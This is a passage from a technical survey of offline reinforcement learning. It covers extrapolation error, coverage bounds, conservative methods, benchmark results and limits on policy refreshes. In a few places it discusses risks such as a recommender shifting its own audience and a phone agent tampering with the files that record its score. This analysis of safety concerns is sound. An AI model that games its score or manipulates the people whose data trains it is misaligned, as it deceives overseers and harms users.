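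Missing actions are the most obvious cause of extrapolation error, but Fujimoto and colleagues list two others. If an action has random outcomes, a few examples may misrepresent them. Training also gives the most weight to whatever is common in the log, so a network can fit the collector's most frequent actions closely but remain inaccurate about the ones the new policy would choose.

The problem can occur even when the log contains only optimal behavior. Fujimoto and colleagues describe an environment with two states. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second, where action B gives no reward and leads back to the first. The best policy alternates between A and B, and the log contains one example of each. A method that estimates an action's value from examples of the same action in similar states will therefore give each action the same value in both states. With a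 discount factor of 0.99, it estimates 50.25 for A and 49.75 for B. Both estimates are correct for the states where the actions were logged, but the resulting policy chooses A in both states, even though A gives no reward in the second.

More data of the same kind may not help either. Levine and colleagues describe an "unlearning" effect in a simulated running task, in which a policy trained offline first improved and then got sharply worse with further training, while its value estimates became increasingly wrong. Larger datasets did not generally prevent this decline, even though it resembles ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes a small dataset. Conservative methods, such as the form of Q-learning used in the *Overcooked* experiments, address the problem more directly.

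A myopic learner avoids part of the problem because its targets contain only immediate rewards, so errors about unseen actions cannot spread to other estimates. Once deployed, it may still choose the most overrated of ten unseen actions and receive 1.54 less than it expected, but this error will not build up into a bias of 152.

### Reweighting the log

There is a way to evaluate a new policy without guessing the values of unseen actions. *Importance weighting* counts a logged episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the collector to take the same actions. If $\pi$ is the new policy, $\beta$ the collector and $G$ the return of an episode, then

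$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\!\left[\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) G\right].$$

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out. The estimate is correct on average as long as the collector has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

Very few logged episodes may contribute to the estimate of a new policy's return. Suppose the new policy takes 20 specific actions in order, and the collector picks the right one half the time at each step. Only about one episode in a million ($2^{20}$) matches the whole sequence, and it receives a weight of about a million. With 100,000 logged episodes, there is a 91% chance that none match, which would make the estimate zero. If one does match, the estimate will be about ten times too high. Even if every matching episode had the same return, engineers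 would need about 105 million episodes to bring the standard error down to 10% of the true value.

Levine and colleagues describe several ways to lessen this problem. Later actions cannot affect earlier rewards, so the reward at step 5 needs a weight of only $2^5 = 32$. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Other methods estimate how much more often the new policy would visit each state, instead of multiplying ratios along a whole episode. Even then, importance weighting works best when the new policy is close to the collector's.

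It also works much better for short episodes. If a recommender picks one article and its reward is a single click, the largest weight in this example is 2. Designers willing to treat each recommendation as its own episode therefore lose less performance by fixing the data-collecting policy than designers who need the learned policy to plan ahead.

### Agents that trained on another agent's data

Deep Q-learning and related algorithms are off-policy, but they had mostly learned from their own recent experience. Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happened without that experience, mainly on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm related to Q-learning that handles continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints.

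In the first of three experiments, one agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and a second agent then trained on everything the first had recorded. In the second, two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing store of data, but only one of them added to it. In the third, an expert agent recorded a million steps, and a new agent learned from them.

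In all three, the agent that gathered no data did much worse than the one that did. When the two trained side by side, the gap appeared in every trial, and only the agent that acted had stable value estimates. The failure was especially clear with the expert's data. The new agent soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task. An expert makes few mistakes, so its log contains few examples of bad actions leading to poor results.

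*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar problem in Atari video games. Several existing algorithms, trained on data from a single policy, did worse than both that policy and an online learner.

### Two learners with the same data

The side-by-side result is surprising because both agents had the same data and used the same algorithm. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) investigates it in much more detail. Its design comes from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

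In the machine version, an active and a passive learner have identical network designs but different random starting parameters. They train on the same examples in the same order, but only the active learner chooses the actions that produce them. Ostrovski and colleagues trained such pairs on 57 Atari games, for up to 200 million steps per game. The passive learner generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. Halfway through training, the actions the two learners rated best differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive learner strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training.

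This design rules out less data, worse data and a weaker network as reasons the passive learner did worse. The passive learner lacked data about its own mistakes. When the active learner overrates an action, it takes that action, and the result enters the shared data. The passive learner started from different parameters, so it overrates different actions, which the active learner may have no reason to try.

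Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the conditions, mostly on four representative games:

| Change | Effect on the passive learner |
| --- | --- |
| It uses the active learner's value targets | Overestimation disappears, but most of the performance gap remains |
| The active learner acts more randomly | The gap narrows |
| It draws on a larger store of past data | Its decline mostly slows rather than stops |
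| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| It trains only the last layer of its network and shares the rest | It does about as well as the active learner |
| It gathers 10–20% of its own training data | The gap shrinks substantially |
| It gathers half of its own training data | The gap disappears |

The first row qualifies the account of extrapolation error above. The main problem is the network's poor predictions for actions that are rare in the data, and bootstrapping only makes those errors larger. In another test, the passive learner predicted the returns that had followed each action, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the targets. Its predictions were accurate for the actions the collector usually took and poor for the rare ones, and choosing the action with the highest prediction was enough to ruin its play.

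One version of the experiment matches the proposal to freeze the behavior policy almost exactly. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally for a while and then copied it. They froze the original and trained the copy on data the original kept gathering. The copy began with the same parameters as the original, so at first the two had the same policy. The copy's performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. It did somewhat better when the original took more random actions.

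A skilled, consistent collector rarely takes any action but the one it favors, so most of the data about other actions comes from random exploration. If a policy has ten actions and explores with an ε of 0.1, it takes each action it doesn't favor on only about 1% of visits to a state. A learner trained on this data learns a lot about what the collector already does and very little about the alternatives, and small errors in its estimates of those alternatives can change which action it chooses.

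Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning without strong safeguards is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Their agents had none of the conservative corrections that offline methods now use. Offline training can succeed even without these corrections when the data are suitable. Levine and colleagues point out that ordinary methods can do very well on data from a collector that picks every action equally often, because no action is unfamiliar. They also describe a robot that learned to grasp objects effectively from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably.

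### How much coverage is enough?

Theorists measure *coverage* by comparing how often the new policy would visit each combination of state and action with how often the data contain it. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the first frequency and $\mu(s,a)$ the second. The coverage ratio is

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

A short calculation shows why this ratio appears in error bounds. If $e(s,a)$ is the error in a value estimate, then

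$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, e(s,a)^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\, \mu(s,a)\, e(s,a)^2 \;\le\; C \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, e(s,a)^2.$$

The average squared error under the new policy can therefore be up to $C$ times the average squared error in the data. Suppose a frozen recommender shows investigative articles on 1% of visits, and the best policy would show them on 50%. Then $C$ is 50, and an average squared error of 0.01 in the log could be as high as 0.5 under the best policy. If the log contains no such articles, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

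For the 20-step plan, coverage can be as bad as importance weighting. If each sequence of actions leads to a different state, the log contains the plan's final state about once in a million episodes. But a robot can often reach a doorway by many routes, so the log may contain the doorway frequently even if it never contains the best route there, and the ratio is then much smaller. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) notes that the mismatch bounds assumed by theorists can still be exponential in the length of the task in the worst case.

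In ordinary prediction, a good enough model can often make up for imperfect coverage. If the right answer is a weighted sum of known features, and the data vary enough in every feature, a model can learn the weights and apply them to cases it has never seen. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that this fails for decisions over many steps. Even if the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ features and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ examples to estimate a policy's value over $H$ steps.

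Their proof uses a simple environment. With $d = 20$ and $H = 10$, each step has ten ordinary states, which the log covers, and one special state, which it doesn't. In each ordinary state, one of the two actions leads to the next step's special state. The features make the value of a special state $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the value of taking that action in an ordinary state at the same step. Values therefore grow by a factor of about 3.2 with each step back from the end, and by 100,000 over all ten steps.

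In one version of this environment, all rewards average 0 and the special starting state is worth 0. In the other version, the final rewards in the ordinary states average 0.00001 and the starting state is worth 1. Each of those final rewards is either 1 or −1, and their average is the only thing in the log that differs between the versions. A learner needs about ten billion examples to detect such a small difference. If it could act once in the starting state, it would see a reward of 0 in the first version and about 0.68 in the second.

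Wang and colleagues also analyze a standard method of estimating values and find that the mismatches at each step multiply together in its error bound. If each of ten steps contributes a factor of 2, the bound on the squared error rises about a thousandfold. With only one step, the difficulty disappears and offline learning becomes ordinary prediction.

The log in this result covers the features but not the special states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, prove that covering every reachable state isn't enough either. In their example, the coverage ratio is at most 16 for every possible policy, and the learner only has to decide which of two value functions is correct. The number of examples it needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

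The example comes down to one decision. Action 1 gives a known payment. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, and from there to a prize with some fixed probability. The log also contains decoy states, which action 2 never reaches. There are two possibilities:

| | Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | Chance of the prize after action 2 | Share of logged intermediate steps that lead to the prize | Better choice |
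| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | Action 1 |
| Second version | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | Action 2 |

The log consists of separate steps. Some show which intermediate state followed action 2, and others show what followed an intermediate state. To connect them, the learner needs the same state to appear more than once, which rarely happens when there are very many states. An online learner could choose action 2 a few dozen times and count the prizes.

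A log of complete episodes would also settle this case. But Foster and colleagues also prove that when the states and actions in the data come from a mixture of real policies, the number of examples must grow with the number of states, or else exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective length of the task.

These are worst cases that the researchers built to be hard, so they don't predict that offline training will fail for a given recommender or robot. But they rule out a general guarantee that broad data and a sufficiently expressive network are enough. Positive results need stronger assumptions. A common one is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that the learner can represent the targets it computes from any value function it can represent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that using a richer set of functions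 can make this assumption less accurate. It also tries to replace another standard requirement, that the data cover every policy the learner might consider, with coverage of a single good policy. That would be easier to arrange, though engineers usually don't know in advance what a good policy would visit.

### Correction and influence use the same loop

The active learner does better in these experiments because changes in its estimates change its actions, and therefore the data it later collects. The same feedback allows a learner to cause auto-induced distributional shift. Freezing the policy that collects the data stops the learner from influencing which people and tasks it sees next, but also stops it from testing its own mistakes.

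Suppose a recommender overrates inflammatory articles. If it learns online, it shows them to readers, gets fewer clicks than expected and lowers its estimate. But some moderate readers may leave. If those who stay like inflammatory articles, clicks recover and the estimate rises again because the recommender has changed the audience it was measuring. If a fixed policy collects the data, the learner doesn't drive anyone away during training, but it may keep its mistaken estimate until release and then show the articles to everyone.

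This conflict is more serious when episodes can't be reset, as with a news audience, a market or a published social media post. Every Atari game starts afresh, so a learner can gather half of its data itself without making later games easier. The same is true of a simulator, or of a phone that engineers fully wipe between tasks. Designers can then let the learner correct itself within each episode and still prevent it from influencing later ones.

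A possible compromise for systems like these is to have the learner serve a small share of users and the frozen policy serve the rest, since training on 10–20% self-gathered data removed much of the gap on Atari. Those percentages may not carry over to a recommender, and even a small share gives the learner some influence over its future data. The learning algorithm determines whether training would reward the learner for using that influence, as in the prisoner's dilemma against its own past.

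Engineers could also make the frozen collector more random, which improves coverage without giving the learner any influence, but some users then receive arbitrary choices. Randomness helps less in long tasks, because a collector that picks the right action half the time will rarely get 20 steps in a row right and reach the situations a skilled policy would face. Collecting data from those situations requires a more skilled policy, and the obvious candidate is the one the learner has just produced.

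## How much do conservative methods recover?

Before replacing the collector, engineers can try to learn more from the data they already have, usually with *conservative* or *pessimistic* methods. If the log contains few examples of an action, the learner lowers the action's estimated value or avoids the action altogether. These methods prevent much of the damage from extrapolation error, but they also keep the new policy close to what the collector did.

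### A penalty for thin evidence

The idea is simplest when decisions don't affect one another and the learner can count its examples. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these worse actions appears in the log only once and happened to give 1, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose it. They prove that this kind of mistake can lower the reward by almost 0.3 per decision on average, even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the log.

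Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as examples accumulate. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the average logged reward of action $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $N(a)$ the number of examples, and $A$ the number of actions. The learner picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

This is a *lower confidence bound*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate differs from the true value by at most its penalty. For ten actions and $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is 1.95 after one example and 0.02 after 10,000. The lucky action therefore scores −0.95, and a reliable action with 10,000 examples scores 0.48.

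The guarantee takes one line. If $\hat a$ is the chosen action, $a$ is any other, and $r$ is the true average reward, then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within its penalty of the true value, and the middle step holds because the learner chose the action with the highest score. So the learner's choice is at most $2b(a)$ worse than any action $a$, which is 0.04 for an action with 10,000 examples. If the log never contains the action, the algorithm sets the penalty to the largest possible reward, and the guarantee rules nothing out.

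For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a similar penalty at every value update. Up to constants and logarithms, the learner's shortfall against the best policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $N$ the number of examples and $C$ the coverage ratio of the policy it is competing with. The same analysis works for any other policy that the data cover. The learner therefore competes with the best policy the data cover, and the guarantee promises nothing beyond that. Nobody needs to have followed that policy from start to finish, because the learner can join parts of different recordings.

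This guarantee requires far more data for long tasks. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of examples needed by 1,000 to keep the shortfall at the same share of the largest possible return. The best lower bound in the same work rises only tenfold, and Rashidinejad and colleagues believe that changing the algorithm, partly by using a more precise penalty, could close the gap. Pessimism is also not always the best choice. For a single repeated decision, if the collector took the best action more than half the time, copying its most common action gives an error that shrinks exponentially with more data, much faster than the error of the lower confidence bound method.

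### Methods for neural networks

A neural network that controls a robot rarely receives exactly the same state twice, so counting how often each state appears is not useful. Practical methods need another way to identify where data is scarce.

One way is to consider only actions that the collector might have taken. Fujimoto and colleagues, who named extrapolation error, proposed *batch-constrained Q-learning* in the same work. A simplified version trains one network to imitate the collector, draws $M$ candidate actions from it, and takes the one with the highest estimated value:

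$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_j} Q(s, a_j), \qquad a_1, \dots, a_M \sim \hat\beta(\cdot \mid s).$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is a model that imitates the collector. With $M = 1$, the policy just imitates the collector. If the collector takes some action 1% of the time, ten draws include it about 10% of the time and 500 draws almost always do, so a larger $M$ lets the policy choose rarer actions.

*TD3 with behavior cloning* handles the same problem with a penalty. (TD3 is a descendant of DDPG, and behavior cloning means imitation.) The policy outputs an action $\mu(s)$, and training minimizes

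$$-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s,\mu(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu(s) - a\|^2}{n}\right],$$

where $a$ is the logged action, $n$ is the number of action dimensions, and $\bar Q$ is the estimated value, rescaled so that its typical size is about 1. In one dimension, if the value rises with slope $g$, the policy moves a distance of $\alpha g/2$ from the logged action toward higher value. A larger $\alpha$ therefore puts more trust in the estimates. The penalty has an odd side effect when the collector varies its actions. It pulls the policy toward their average, so if a robot sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the penalty pulls toward driving straight at it.

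*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the values instead of the policy. To half the usual squared error it adds

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\, Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The first term is close to the highest value in the state, and the second is the average value of the collector's actions. Training pushes the first down and the second up. If each action has its own table entry, setting the derivative to zero gives

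$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $y$ is the ordinary target and $p(a \mid s)$ is the action's share of the sum of exponentials. Suppose that share is 50% for investigative articles, which the collector showed on 1% of visits. Their estimate then falls by $49\alpha$. An action the collector favored more than $p$ does gets a small bonus, of at most $\alpha$. An action that the log never contains has no target to hold its value up, so training keeps lowering it.

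*Implicit Q-learning*, from Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids asking about unseen actions at all. It learns a value $V(s)$ for each state from logged actions alone, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is an ordinary average. At higher settings, actions that did better than $V$ count for more, and $V$ rises toward the value of the best logged action. If 90% of the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and 10% are worth 1, $V$ is 0.1 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.5 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.92 at $\tau = 0.99$. The final policy imitates the log, but gives exponentially more weight to actions whose value exceeds $V$.

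### Is one improvement step enough?

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, proposed an even simpler method. It estimates the value of each action assuming the collector chooses all later actions, which requires only the next action in the log. It then uses those estimates to improve the policy just once, while keeping it near the collector. In 2021 this did better than more elaborate methods on much of D4RL, then the standard set of offline tasks.

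Further steps can do harm because they all use the same fixed log, so the same errors recur at each step and each new policy exploits them more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has one good square, worth 1, and many bad squares with noisy rewards that average −0.5. After 100 logged walks of 100 steps each, a few bad squares look good by chance. The first improved policy often does best, and later ones drift toward those squares.

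Stopping after one improvement step can also miss good plans. Suppose a plan needs 20 correct actions in a row to earn a reward of 1, and the collector picks correctly half the time. The correct first action is worth only $1/2^{19}$, or about 0.000002, because the estimate assumes that the collector will choose the other 19. Any noise would hide such a small advantage. Repeated improvement can give the first action the full value of the reward, provided the log covers the path to it. In the 2021 experiments, several improvement steps clearly beat one on some of the data from random actions, but one step did better once a surprisingly small share of data from a partly trained policy was mixed in.

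In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (September 2026), Choi, Cho and Hong revisited the question by training chains of up to four policies on nine D4RL datasets from three simulated robots. The first policy in a chain stays near the logged actions, as in TD3 with behavior cloning. Each later policy stays near the one before it, and only the last one acts. The parameter $T$ sets the total size of the move away from the data, which a chain of four divides into four equal parts. They tried 18 values of $T$, with four training runs for each. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

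| Total step size $T$ | One policy | Chain of two | Chain of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 41.4 |

The chains add little at cautious settings, but the single policy often fails at bolder ones. For $T$ above 1.5, its average score was below 20 in 54% of the combinations of task and setting, against 25% for the chain of four. An engineer would try to avoid such settings, though. When Choi and colleagues picked the best $T$ on two of the robots and tested it on the third, the chain of four averaged 78.4 and the single policy 74.8. The chain scored 17 points higher than the single policy on one robot and 9 points lower on another.

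It is also unclear whether the extra steps produced the gain. In a control experiment, the later policies all stayed near the first one instead of near their predecessors. The average score barely changed, though scores on individual tasks moved by as much as 33 points. The gain may also arise because the first policy in a chain moves less and supplies the next actions for the value targets, which keeps those targets closer to the log.

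This is an indirect test of the 2021 proposal, because even the single-policy method here re-estimates values as the policy changes. Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test with implicit Q-learning, whose value estimates do not depend on the policy. Extra steps helped on some tasks, but on two expert datasets the single policy scored well at a setting where the scores of longer chains collapsed. The evidence favors starting with one well-chosen step and adding more mainly to guard against a badly chosen step size. Extra steps offer only limited protection, because the lower bound that Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023) prove on the gain from each new step, in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, weakens as the current policy moves away from the collector.

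### Where results stand on longer tasks

D4RL is still in use, but recent work relies on a harder benchmark, *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has 85 datasets for tasks such as steering robots through mazes and rearranging objects. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out that the logs are not demonstrations of the task used to test the policy. A learner often has to piece together a solution from behavior that served no particular goal.

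*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method, ALBUM, with several others. Each figure below is the mean success rate over five tasks in one maze. ReBRAC is a refinement of TD3 with behavior cloning.

| Maze | Imitation | Implicit Q-learning | ReBRAC | ALBUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot, large | 11% | 53% | 81% | 90% |
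| Four-legged robot, giant | 0% | 4% | 26% | 28% |
| Humanoid robot, large | 0% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

In the first maze, conservative learning recovers a great deal that imitation misses, and *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) has since reached an average of 95%. In the other two, every method in the table mostly fails. Progress is fast on some object-handling tasks. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) averages 74% on four tasks with two cubes, where implicit Q-learning averages 7%. However, the 74% comes from picking each run's best checkpoint by its live score, which an engineer with only a log could not do. Imitation sometimes still does better. In one large maze, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports 71% for a flexible form of imitation, 50% for its own method and 34% for implicit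 Q-learning.

Standard methods can fail at hard tasks even with far more data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of experience for each of four very hard OGBench tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They checked that the data had good coverage and removed test goals that might require unfamiliar behavior. None of the four standard methods they tested, including one imitation method, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involves eight cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, didn't fix this.

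Their explanation is that bootstrapping errors add up over long tasks even when no action is missing from the data. They tested it on a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. An ordinary Q-learner passes value back one position at a time. A second learner used targets that add up the next $n$ logged rewards before relying on an estimate:

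$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_n, a).$$

With $n = 64$, propagating value the same distance takes 1/64 as many bootstrapped updates. Both learners had full-coverage data and the same correct values to learn, but the ordinary learner got worse much faster as the lock grew longer, and its value errors were much larger.

On the four hard tasks, longer targets helped, and so did splitting the policy into one part that picks a subgoal and another that pursues it. Only a method that did both made real progress on all four, though it did not master them. Longer targets depend more on the collector, because they count rewards that the collector's actions earned. They work best if the collector acts nearly optimally over short stretches. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) reduces this dependence by training a network to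 predict where the new policy would be after $n$ steps. Across 100 OGBench tasks, its method's average success rate was 14% higher than the strongest competitor's. The method still penalizes the policy for departing from the logged actions.

Conservative methods stop a learner from choosing actions whose high estimated values the data doesn't support. This is often enough when tasks are short or the policy that collected the data was competent, but it doesn't stop small errors from accumulating over hundreds of steps.

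### Good behavior from the wrong reward

A conservative learner tends to stay where it has data, so it can behave well for reasons unrelated to its reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on robot tasks. For some agents, they replaced every logged reward with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents with these wrong rewards often did better than both the collector and an imitation of it, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward.

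This happens because a Hopper recording stops when the robot falls. The log contains no data from after a fall, and a pessimistic learner assigns the worst possible value to outcomes missing from its data. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent receives −0.5 at every step for moving forward. Its estimated discounted total is −50 if it keeps hopping and −100 if it falls, because it assumes a reward of −1 at every step after a fall. It therefore stays upright, which in this log mostly means hopping forward.

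Li and colleagues prove a general version, in which a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the reward it was given, subject to staying within the data in the long run. They call the tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*. The reward matters a lot if some ways of staying within the data are bad, and hardly at all otherwise.

The failures fit this account. The recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, all last 1,000 steps, so staying close to the data does not favor the better runs, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also hurt performance on datasets that mixed many behavior policies, since these offered more ways to survive. Broad data coverage can thus make a learner with a faulty reward more dangerous, even though it helps a learner with a correct reward find better policies. The effect of wrong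 rewards also depends on the algorithm. With them, conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on a two-legged walking robot, where more thoroughly pessimistic methods often succeeded.

Engineers can use the survival instinct deliberately. Li and colleagues removed every step that incurred a safety cost from the logs, then ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. Their preliminary results were comparable to those of specialized safe-learning methods, except on one family of tasks where other methods also struggled. The approach is attractive where collecting examples of failure would be harmful, as in medicine.

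The same tendency preserves faults in the data. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner can inherit social biases from its log, and that relabeling the data with a different reward may not easily correct them. Suppose a frozen recommender showed inflammatory articles on 95% of visits. Engineers could rescore the log to reward calm articles, but the learner would have little data on them and would heavily discount their estimated value.

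### New exploits and new solutions

A conservative learner cannot distinguish an unfamiliar exploit from an unfamiliar improvement, because it has little evidence about either. If a phone agent is trained on logs in which nobody tampered with the files that record its score, it will probably leave those files alone. It will probably also miss a faster way to do the task that nobody tried. Loosening the penalty on unfamiliar actions makes the agent more likely to discover both the tampering and the faster method.

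The restriction is weaker for plans than for single actions. Conservative Q-learning's penalties did not stop the *Overcooked* agent from learning its plate maneuver, because the parts of that maneuver appeared in the recordings. An agent could learn an exploit made of several ordinary actions in the same way.

Pessimism does not correct a misleading log either. In the 90/10 log from the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating looks better than defecting by 0.14 if the previous move is missing. With 10,000 examples of each action, a lower-confidence-bound penalty would be less than 0.03 for both. The learner would still choose to cooperate, because the penalty depends on the number of examples and does not account for the bias caused by the missing move.

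Staying near the collector offers some protection after release. If similar policies affect people in similar ways, a policy that departs only slightly from its collector should affect its surroundings in much the same way. The safety of the new policy therefore depends on the collector. A close copy of a recommender with a stable audience will probably keep that audience stable, but if the original drives moderate readers away, the copy probably will too.

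## How few policy refreshes can training manage with?

A penalty on unfamiliar actions can't help if the log doesn't contain the behavior a task requires. Engineers then have to replace the frozen policy with a better one, usually the one they have just trained, and use it to collect the next batch of data. This is called a *policy refresh*. Offline learning uses no refreshes, and ordinary online learning may use a million. Engineers who want to limit a learner's influence on its data can cap the number of refreshes. How low the cap can be depends mostly on how much the learner still has to discover.

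### Counting changes of policy

Researchers first studied limits on policy refreshes because new policies are hard to release. A hospital may have to approve each new treatment rule before anyone follows it. A recommender can collect millions of data points in minutes, but a new version may take weeks to deploy.

In *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019) treat a policy as a table with one entry for each state at each step of the episode, and count the changes to these entries during training. Their version of Q-learning updates its estimates after every episode but acts on an older copy of them. It updates the copy only when the number of times it has tried an action in a state reaches the next in a series of growing thresholds. The number of changes therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The algorithm's *regret*,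 its total shortfall against the best policy, has the same bound as that of a similar Q-learner that updates its policy all the time.

They also prove a lower limit for problems with $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions. An algorithm that changes at most $HSA/2$ entries loses, in the worst case, an average of at least $H/4$ in reward per episode, however many episodes it runs. For example, with 10 steps, 5 states, 4 actions and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, an algorithm that changes no more than 100 entries can lose an average of at least 2.5 out of a possible 10 per episode.

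This limit is less demanding than it seems, because the table has only 50 entries and a single new policy can change all of them. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts changes of the whole policy. An algorithm that uses only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state at the same step, needs on the order of $HSA$ changes before its average loss can shrink toward zero. It needs on the order of $HSA \log\log T$ changes to achieve the best possible growth of regret over $T$ steps.

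The double logarithm hardly grows. Their algorithm works in stages, and at the end of each stage it discards every policy that is clearly worse than the best. Stage $k$ lasts $2K^{1-1/2^k}$ episodes, where $K$ is the planned total, so a million episodes take four stages and a trillion take five. The algorithm shows what is possible but isn't practical, because it has to go through every policy it hasn't yet discarded. Even the small problem has $4^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$.

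Changing the policy lets the learner influence its data only if the change depends on what the learner has learned. Suppose engineers list 20 policies in advance and run each for a week. The collector changes 19 times, but the learner's updates affect none of these changes. Qiao and colleagues also describe a simpler algorithm that explores without knowing the reward. It makes at most $2HSA$ changes, or 400 in the small problem, but it chooses its policies in only 11 groups, one for each step of the episode and a final one for all steps together. The first group needs no data, so earlier results affect later data collection only 10 times.

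These results concern learning within an episode. Qiao and colleagues assume that every episode starts from the same state. Bai and colleagues let an adversary who knows the algorithm choose the starting state, but they compare the learner with the best policy from that same state, so regret doesn't measure whether the learner has made later starting states easier or harder.

### Why one deployment is often not enough

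A policy that acts partly at random can test many actions at once, which considerably lowers the number of refreshes needed. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask how many batches of data, which they call deployments, an algorithm must collect to find a nearly optimal policy if the policy collecting the data stays fixed within each batch. The fixed policy may be a random mixture of many others, but the batches can't be astronomically large.

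Their lower limit comes from a problem like a long combination lock. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with ten possible actions at each. One action continues along a hidden path, and the other nine leave it for good. Every route gives about the same reward, except that one state at the end of the path leads to slightly more on average. Each deployment collects a million episodes.

An agent that chooses at random makes six correct choices in a row about once in a million episodes. The first deployment can therefore reveal only about the first six steps of the path. The second can follow those steps and search the next few. With $d$ actions, $H$ steps and $N$ episodes per deployment, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of deployments must exceed

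$$\frac{H-2}{2\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil} = \frac{98}{2 \times 8} \approx 6.1.$$

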